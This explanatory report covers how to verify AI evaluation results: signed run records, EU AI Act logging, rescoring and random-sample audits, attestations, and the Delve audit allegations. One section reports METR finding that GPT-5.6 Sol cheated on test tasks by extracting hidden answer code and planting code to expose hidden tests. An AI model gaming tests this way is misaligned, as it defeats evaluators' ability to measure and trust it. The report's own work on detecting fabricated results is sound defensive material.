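To use K-Veritas, a researcher types its name in front of the command that starts the experiment. The program records what the experiment prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor, memory and disk use every second. At the end it computes one hash over all of this and sends only the hash to an outside service, which signs it.

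The outside service also registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted runs, and the final report gives the total and the number the author kept. For the small model trained on children's stories, the report lists one run, which was kept, and no failures. If the laboratory ran its 200-task test five times under K-Veritas and published the best score, readers would see from the count that there were four other runs.

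Staff could avoid this by making the first four runs without K-Veritas, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. The count would be more convincing if staff could reach the model only through K-Veritas, much as Dai and colleagues' harness could reach its model only through the logging program.

Keita and Homan state the protection as a formula:

Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here *R* is the record that the observing software made, *R** is any other record, and σ* is the signature offered with it. The chance that a different record passes the check is at most the chance of forging a signature (ε_sig) plus the chance of finding two records with the same hash (ε_hash), both of which are practically zero. The formula practically rules out undetected changes to *R*, but it doesn't guarantee that *R* describes a genuine experiment.

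A public record from October 2026 illustrates this limit. The run lasted 1.8 seconds and used no measurable processor time, which according to the report was too little activity to judge for consistency. The signature still ties the figures to the code that printed them. A short script that prints an invented score would get a similar record, although anyone who read the script would notice. An evaluation that sends questions to a model on another company's servers might also leave little local activity, because the model runs there.

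Someone who controls the operating system or the computer's firmware can feed K-Veritas false measurements. Keita and Homan accept that software alone can't prevent this, and they plan to add hardware-based protection. Anyone who steals the service's signing key could sign anything. A record can be genuine even if the researcher designed the experiment badly.

They respond to the objection that determined cheats will find a way by arguing that the record makes cheating harder. A cheat who would otherwise need only a text editor has to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system. The extra work would probably have stopped the laboratory's employee, who had one evening to fill 40 gaps, but it would matter less to a firm with spare computers and a large contract at stake.

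### Cost, privacy and the power to sign

The computing overhead is modest. Dai and colleagues' logging program added about a millisecond to each model call, and a Sello receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte. Storage overhead can be larger. The outside log took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder saved each version. Keeping one copy would reduce this to 1.08 times. Organising a second recorder under separate control is probably harder, but none of these studies measured that work.

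Privacy is a more serious problem, because hiding data from an outside party limits what it can vouch for. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' tests contains the full text of every message, which could include patient records or secret test questions. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim. Sello hides the contents, but anyone can see which service signed a receipt and link the receipts for one token. K-Veritas reveals the least. The signing service receives only hashes, so it can't examine the run it signs for.

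For companies that don't want to disclose their hardware, Keita and Homan propose a minimal record with only final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. That would leave out the measurements of computer activity, the part of the record that makes an invented run hard to pass off as real. A company that wanted to hide an invented run could choose this minimal record.

A single signing service would also have considerable power over whose results count. It could refuse to sign, make mistakes or shut down. Keita and Homan call this objection serious. They want an independent non-profit organisation to maintain an open standard and several services to be able to sign. They describe a signature as advice to reviewers. But in the last stage of their plan, which they expect to take three to eight years, conferences would either give unsigned papers extra scrutiny or reject them without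 review, and rejection would make the signature a requirement.

They have also built the service they want conferences to adopt. If the service closed, readers could still check the records it had already signed, because checking requires only the report and the public key.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to technically allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and give authorities access on request, according to the summary in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

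Article 12 concerns the logs a system writes as it operates. Test results belong mainly in the technical documentation, which should cover the training, testing and validation processes used (recital 71 of the Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). A system can therefore meet the logging duty even if its documentation reports tests that nobody ran.

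These duties have been postponed. Logging was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, moved the date:

| Systems | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's stated reason for the delay was that standards, other guidance and national authorities were not ready, as Mahale (2026) notes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. People affected by certain decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but because of the delay, the logs that could support one won't be compulsory until at least December 2027.

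Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An operator could comply with a log that only its own software writes, but by Zhao's proof such a log could never confirm that a person approved every email. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but still fail to show that a person could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. If several agents share a decision, the evidence may also be spread over several logs, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log will then contain the whole decision.

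Even a complete list of steps can omit something that an explanation needs. Mahale built a simple four-step model of an agent in which a document search helps decide the outcome and an earlier step has no effect on it. If an investigator tries to find out which step mattered by replaying the run from each one, with new random choices afterwards, the earlier step appears to have exactly the same effect as the search.

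If the log includes the original random choices, she can reuse them, and the useless step correctly shows no effect. The search usually shows an effect, but in about one run in ten its direct and indirect influences cancel and its measured effect is also zero. A measured effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

### The draft standards

Standards could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the record-keeping duty to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. In September 2026 that standard was still a final draft, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao criticizes current guidance for not identifying the records needed to settle a claim, but had no access to either text, so the criticism may not apply to these standards.

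It does apply to three drafts that Zhao reviewed:

| Draft | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 (July 2026) | Public documentation of AI datasets and models | Documentation of whole systems, including approval steps |
| NIST AI 200-2 (August 2026) | Methods for evaluating AI systems | Which records would settle a claim about a particular system |
| AIMS (September 2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force | Identity, permissions and audit records for AI agents | The policy an agent must follow and how to judge compliance |

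AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One field holds the action the agent requested, but the minimum doesn't include details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet this minimum without showing whether the agent wrote to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper. Zhao proposes that the standards bind each approval to those details. The standards should also ask every operator to name a second log writer, such as a mail gateway, for each important kind of action, and to compare the two records routinely.

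## Independent recounting and repeated runs

A mail gateway's log can confirm that an email was sent, but readers of an evaluation report usually also want to know whether the score is right. They can check by recounting, which means working out the result again from the source material or by repeating the work.

### Re-adding, rescoring and repeating

Suppose the laboratory publishes a score of 61 per cent, or 122 passes in 200 tasks. Staff ran only 160 of the tasks, which produced 98 passes. The employee invented results for the other 40, with 24 passes and 16 failures so that they would look like the rest.

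An auditor can start by re-adding the scores in the published table, which takes a minute and needs nothing from the laboratory. She would notice if the employee had written 71 per cent above a table with 122 passes. She would not catch his 40 invented rows this way, because they add up correctly.

To rescore, the auditor runs the grading code on each saved transcript, or has a person or a second model grade it, and compares the new scores with the old ones. This exposes a score that someone changed from fail to pass without altering the transcript. It also exposes the 40 invented scores, because they have no transcripts to grade.

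An outside evaluator can recount the results only if the laboratory shares its transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues expect many developers to refuse, citing trade secrets, privacy and the risk that test questions leak into training data. They propose removing sensitive details and giving access only to independent evaluators. They also want developers to release logs by default when they publish a model's scores. Some public rankings of coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, already publish logs.

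Repeating means running the tasks again on the same version of the model with the same settings. Repeating all 200 tasks would take 100 machine-hours. If the employee had asked a language model to write 40 transcripts to match his scores, rescoring would probably confirm the scores, and only a repeat could contradict them. A matching result doesn't prove that the laboratory ran the task, because an invented "pass" for an easy task will usually turn out to be right, like the agent's lucky guess that all 48 tests pass.

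| What the laboratory did | Re-adding | Rescoring | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 71 per cent above a table that adds up to 61 | Exposes it | Exposes it | Probably exposes it |
| Changed a fail to a pass and left the transcript alone | No | Exposes it | Only if the model fails again |
| Invented 40 scores without transcripts | No | Exposes them | Only where the model's result differs |
| Invented 40 scores and 40 transcripts | No | Rarely | Only where the model's result differs |
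| Ran the test five times and published the best run | No | No | Rarely |

### How many entries to check

An auditor can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share *f* of the entries is false and she checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a true entry, so the chance that all *n* checks do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In the laboratory's file, *f* is 0.2. With 14 checks, 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044, so she has a 95.6 per cent chance of finding at least one invented score. This calculation assumes that she can draw the same task twice. If she draws 14 different tasks, the chance is 96.1 per cent.

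| Share of entries that are false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks is roughly 3 divided by *f*, and it hardly depends on the length of the log. If a fifth of the entries are false, fourteen checks are enough whether the log has 200 entries or two million. In a short log with few false entries, she needs somewhat fewer checks than the table suggests, but still many. If two of the 200 scores were invented, she would have to check 155 different tasks.

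Sampling suits a reader who worries about widespread fabrication, but it's a poor way to find a single false entry, which may be the one that matters. The release checklist has only 12 boxes, so the reader should verify all of them.

The formula also assumes that checking a false entry always detects it. That is nearly true when the auditor asks for a transcript that doesn't exist, but much less so if she can only repeat the task. If the model passes 61 per cent of tasks and the employee invented passes at the same rate, his invented result will match hers about 52 per cent of the time (0.61² + 0.39²). Even if the model gave the same result on every attempt, 14 repeats would have only about a 75 per cent chance of exposing him, and she would need 30 to reach 95 per cent.

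If 1 per cent of a log's entries were false, 14 checks would find nothing wrong 87 per cent of the time, so 14 clean checks don't show that a log has no false entries. One false entry in the sample is a good reason to stop sampling and check every entry.

### Drawing the sample after the laboratory seals the record

If an auditor announces in advance which tasks she will check, an employee can run those properly and invent scores for the others, and all her checks will pass. The laboratory should therefore deposit a hash of the record with an outside party before the auditor draws her sample.

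The seal has to cover the transcripts as well as the scores. Otherwise staff could wait for the draw, run the 14 tasks on 14 machines in half an hour, and hand over the new transcripts as the originals. If the laboratory deposited the root of a Merkle tree, it can prove that each of the 14 transcripts was in the sealed record without revealing the other 186. The auditor should count a missing transcript as a failed check, because otherwise staff could claim that the transcript for any invented score had been lost.

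Neither the auditor nor the laboratory should be able to influence which tasks are checked. An auditor who picks tasks by eye may favour the first page or the odd-looking rows, and an employee who knows her habits can prepare for them. A public randomness beacon prevents this if the two sides agree on a rule beforehand, for instance that the beacon's number at 09:00 on Friday will seed a program that picks 14 tasks. Anyone can then repeat the selection, and the laboratory can't complain that the auditor singled out its worst results.

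A beacon is safer than the log's own hash for choosing the tasks, because the employee can compute the hash before he seals the log. He can add a space somewhere in the log, see which 14 tasks the new hash selects, and try again if any of them is invented. About one version in 26 selects only real tasks, so a short script would find one almost at once. With a beacon he gets one attempt, because the beacon's number doesn't exist until after he has sealed the log.

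### One set of runs and three results

Two people can rescore the same honest runs and get very different results if they disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses them to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

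GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests.

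| How to score the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's ability.

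An outsider who saw only "11.3 hours" and rescored the runs by counting every pass would get such a different figure that she might suspect fraud, though nobody fabricated anything here. A developer could also choose the scoring rule after seeing the results and publish 270 hours without inventing any scores. The plan that the evaluator commits to beforehand should therefore state how to score cheating. A fixed rule still leaves some judgement, because someone has to recognise the cheating, and an attempt that nobody notices counts as a success.

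Rescoring can also reveal faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can deal with a simulated airline customer while following company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the better agents did worse. Two language models then used the logs to judge whether each answer deserved a pass, without seeing the original grade. The researchers also checked the questions by hand.

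The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. This test is usually scored by the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts. When the researchers left out the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

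Those two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was bound to roughly double the average score. The search also began with tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to find answer keys that accept wrong answers. The errors look real, since Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of them.

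Grading errors of this kind are fairly common. The same paper cites a scoring bug in METR's tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 per cent, and an overly strict rule on another test, CORE-Bench, that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17 per cent. A different score in a recount therefore needs to be explained before anyone alleges fabrication.

### How much variation to allow

A repeated run can differ from the original because language models choose their words partly at random. Outputs can vary even with the randomness switched off, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. An auditor has to know how much two honest runs usually differ before she can say that a reported score is too high.

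Suppose she repeats the laboratory's 200 tasks five times and gets 58, 61, 60, 63 and 59 per cent. The mean is 60.2 and the standard deviation is 1.9. The range in which one further run should fall 95 per cent of the time is

mean ± 2.78 × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/5)

The multiplier 2.78 comes from the *t* distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five runs. The range is about 54 to 66 per cent, so a reported 61 per cent is consistent with it, but if the reported figure is 71 per cent, she should ask to see the transcripts behind it.

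The same test would miss the employee's 40 invented scores, because they leave the total at 61 per cent. He could even have marked 33 of the 40 as passes, for a total of 65.5 per cent, and stayed inside the range.

Comparing single tasks is more sensitive, because a model passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. Suppose the auditor repeats each of her 14 sampled tasks ten times. On one of them the record lists a pass, but the model fails all ten repeats. If its true chance of passing is *p*, an honest record would look like this with a probability of

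*p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰

If a task has a pass rate of *p*, the chance of one pass followed by ten failed repeats is largest when *p* is 1/11, where it is about 3.5 per cent. The result is therefore unusual however hard the task is. One such task among 14 could still be bad luck, but three or more would occur in at most about 1 per cent of honest logs. The 140 repeats take 70 machine-hours, not much less than running the whole test again, but they give more evidence about individual entries.

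Both calculations assume that the auditor is testing the same system. The provider may have changed the model since March, a website the agent used may have closed, or a slower machine may make more tasks time out. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The auditor should set her tolerance before she starts and treat a result outside it as a reason to ask about the transcripts.

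An auditor who has access to the model but little computing time can feed a transcript back through it and check that each piece of the model's text was reasonably likely given what came before. This is much quicker than generating the text again, and it would often expose a transcript written by hand or with a different model. A forger could get past this check by giving the right model invented tool outputs and saving its genuine replies.

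### Proofs that a computation took place

Often the auditor can't repeat the run because the laboratory won't give an outsider the model. Two techniques let the laboratory provide evidence about the original run instead.

With trusted hardware, the evidence comes from a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer. The chip runs the test program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The program hashes the model, the questions and the answers, and the chip signs those hashes together with a hash of the program to produce an attestation. The auditor checks the attestation with the manufacturer's public key and learns that a model with a particular hash gave particular answers, without seeing the model.

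Confidential computing adds little computing time. In 2024 researchers at Phala, a company that sells it, measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chip for most typical language model queries. Nearly all of the slowdown came from moving data to and from the chip.

Someone who can open the machine may be able to extract the key. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory. They recovered keys from Intel and AMD systems and forged attestations with parts that cost less than $1,000. Unlike most cloud customers, a laboratory that tests its own model in its own building has physical access to the machines, so its attestations would be more convincing if an outside company ran them.

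A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The laboratory first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each answer, it then produces a short proof that the committed parameters give that answer to the question asked. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the parameters. She need not allow for random variation, because the proof covers the original run rather than a new one.

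Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described zkLLM, which could prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If each of the laboratory's tasks involved 50 calls to such a model, the full test would need 10,000 proofs. At 15 minutes each, they would take 2,500 machine-hours, compared with 100 for the test itself. Proving only the 14 sampled tasks would take 175 hours, which is still longer than repeating all 200 tasks. The strongest models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

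Zero-knowledge proofs and attestations can show what a model wrote, but they leave much of an agent's run uncovered, because website replies and the results of programs on other machines come from outside the protected calculation. They also don't reveal runs that the laboratory left out. Unless the laboratory has committed to the parameters of the model it intends to release, it could prove a score for a stronger model instead.

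### What an auditor must be independent of

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so a fee alone can't disqualify someone. The client's control over things like the sample, access to records and the wording of the report matters more.

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol with access that OpenAI provided. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and for that reason it asks the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

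Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR also relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. A recount of those scores would have made the conclusion firmer.

An auditor can also have a financial stake in the tools that produce the evidence, and would then lose money by finding that they don't work. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) argues that an accountant who signs a report on a company's security is not allowed to hold a financial interest in the software that built the security controls, and claims that some audit firms now do. (Arthur Andersen was the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.) The source is a press release from a compliance firm with its own services to sell.

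An AI evaluator would lack financial independence if it owned shares in the developer or sold it test software. The method should be independent too, because an auditor who rescores the transcripts with the laboratory's grading code will reproduce any bug in it. She can use that code first to check whether the laboratory did what it reported, and then grade a sample by her own method. If the grader is a language model, she should prefer one from another company.

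Finally, an auditor shouldn't check her own work, such as a test plan she wrote for the laboratory or a checklist she filled in. The allegations against Delve in 2026 concern the separation between preparing the work and auditing it.

### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. Large customers often require one before they sign a contract with a software company. The company describes its systems and security measures, and the auditor designs and runs the tests, then writes the results and the opinion. A Type II report covers how the measures worked over a period, often several months.

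Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In late December 2025, an e-mail told hundreds of its clients that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been publicly accessible. An anonymous client and people from other client companies then investigated. DeepDelver (2026) published the results in *Delve* in March, alleging that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that willing audit firms signed them.

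The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found that 493 of them had the same sentence about security software in the part that should describe the particular company. This shows that the reports share a template, but not how similar they are overall. The shared wording doesn't prove fabrication either, since many companies have the same security software and an honest adviser might describe it the same way each time.

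The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports state that the auditor couldn't test certain measures because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no client had a security incident, made significant changes to key staff, or lost a customer. Every report omits the same word from its sentence about security incidents, and every report's cyber insurance section has a conclusion about cyber incidents instead of insurance.

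As DeepDelver concedes, it's possible that none of the 259 companies had a security incident in three months, but staff changes are more common. If each company had a 90 per cent chance of having no significant staff change in that period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 1 in 700 billion. If each company's chance were 99 per cent, the combined chance would be about 7 per cent. The pattern appears only when someone compares many reports.

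DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. An auditor could start from such a template and rewrite it after doing the work, so the drafts are stronger evidence of fabrication if the signed reports match them. The results were identical in 259 reports, which suggests that nobody had rewritten those sections, although the leaked files were themselves drafts.

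The third allegation is the closest to retrospective fabrication. According to DeepDelver, the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which the client could accept with a click. Delve also allegedly marked training, device checks and background checks as complete for employees who had missed the start of the audit period and had done none of them. This allegation depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person who admits that their own company adopted false policies and kept quiet when customers relied on them.

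Delve denies the allegations. In an e-mail to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, chief executive Karun Kaushik said that the claims were false and the reports valid. He acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. After the article appeared, the company said that it supplies templates, as its competitors do, and that "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence,'" according to The American Bazaar. It added that clients can choose their own auditor. According to a timeline by Infinity Compliance, Delve compared itself to tax preparation software on 29 March and said, "We have never signed an audit report".

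That reply doesn't address the main allegation, that Delve wrote the conclusions and someone else signed them. If that is true, the signatures were genuine but the reader still learned nothing about the company's security.

On 3 April Delve's founders called the reports "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the reports mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The next day Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. DeepDelver found the licence number of Accorp, an audit firm, already entered in the drafts. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultant's blog.

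Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* treats the dispute as unresolved and notes that nobody can tell how widespread such practices are. It advises companies that rely on SOC 2 reports to ask who performed the audit, whether the auditor had a conflict of interest, and whether the findings make sense. It suggests that a report of zero incidents across hundreds of organisations should make a reader curious. Liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

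An investigator could settle much of this by rechecking 14 of the 259 clients, chosen at random. She could compare each signed report with its draft and ask for evidence of the recorded work from sources Delve doesn't control, such as calendar entries for the board meetings and the laptops' own records of when someone turned on disk encryption. If a fifth of the reports described work that nobody did, she would probably find at least one.

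### Audit rules for AI developers in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor, so a developer could comply by stating that no outside evaluators took part.

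The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An invented score on a published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could fall under this ban, but an invented score on an ordinary coding benchmark might not. The attorney general would still need to find out that the score was invented, and the act doesn't give outsiders a right to the transcripts.

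On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Because the accord has no legal force, it can't compel a company to show its auditor the transcripts or to let the auditor choose which runs to repeat.
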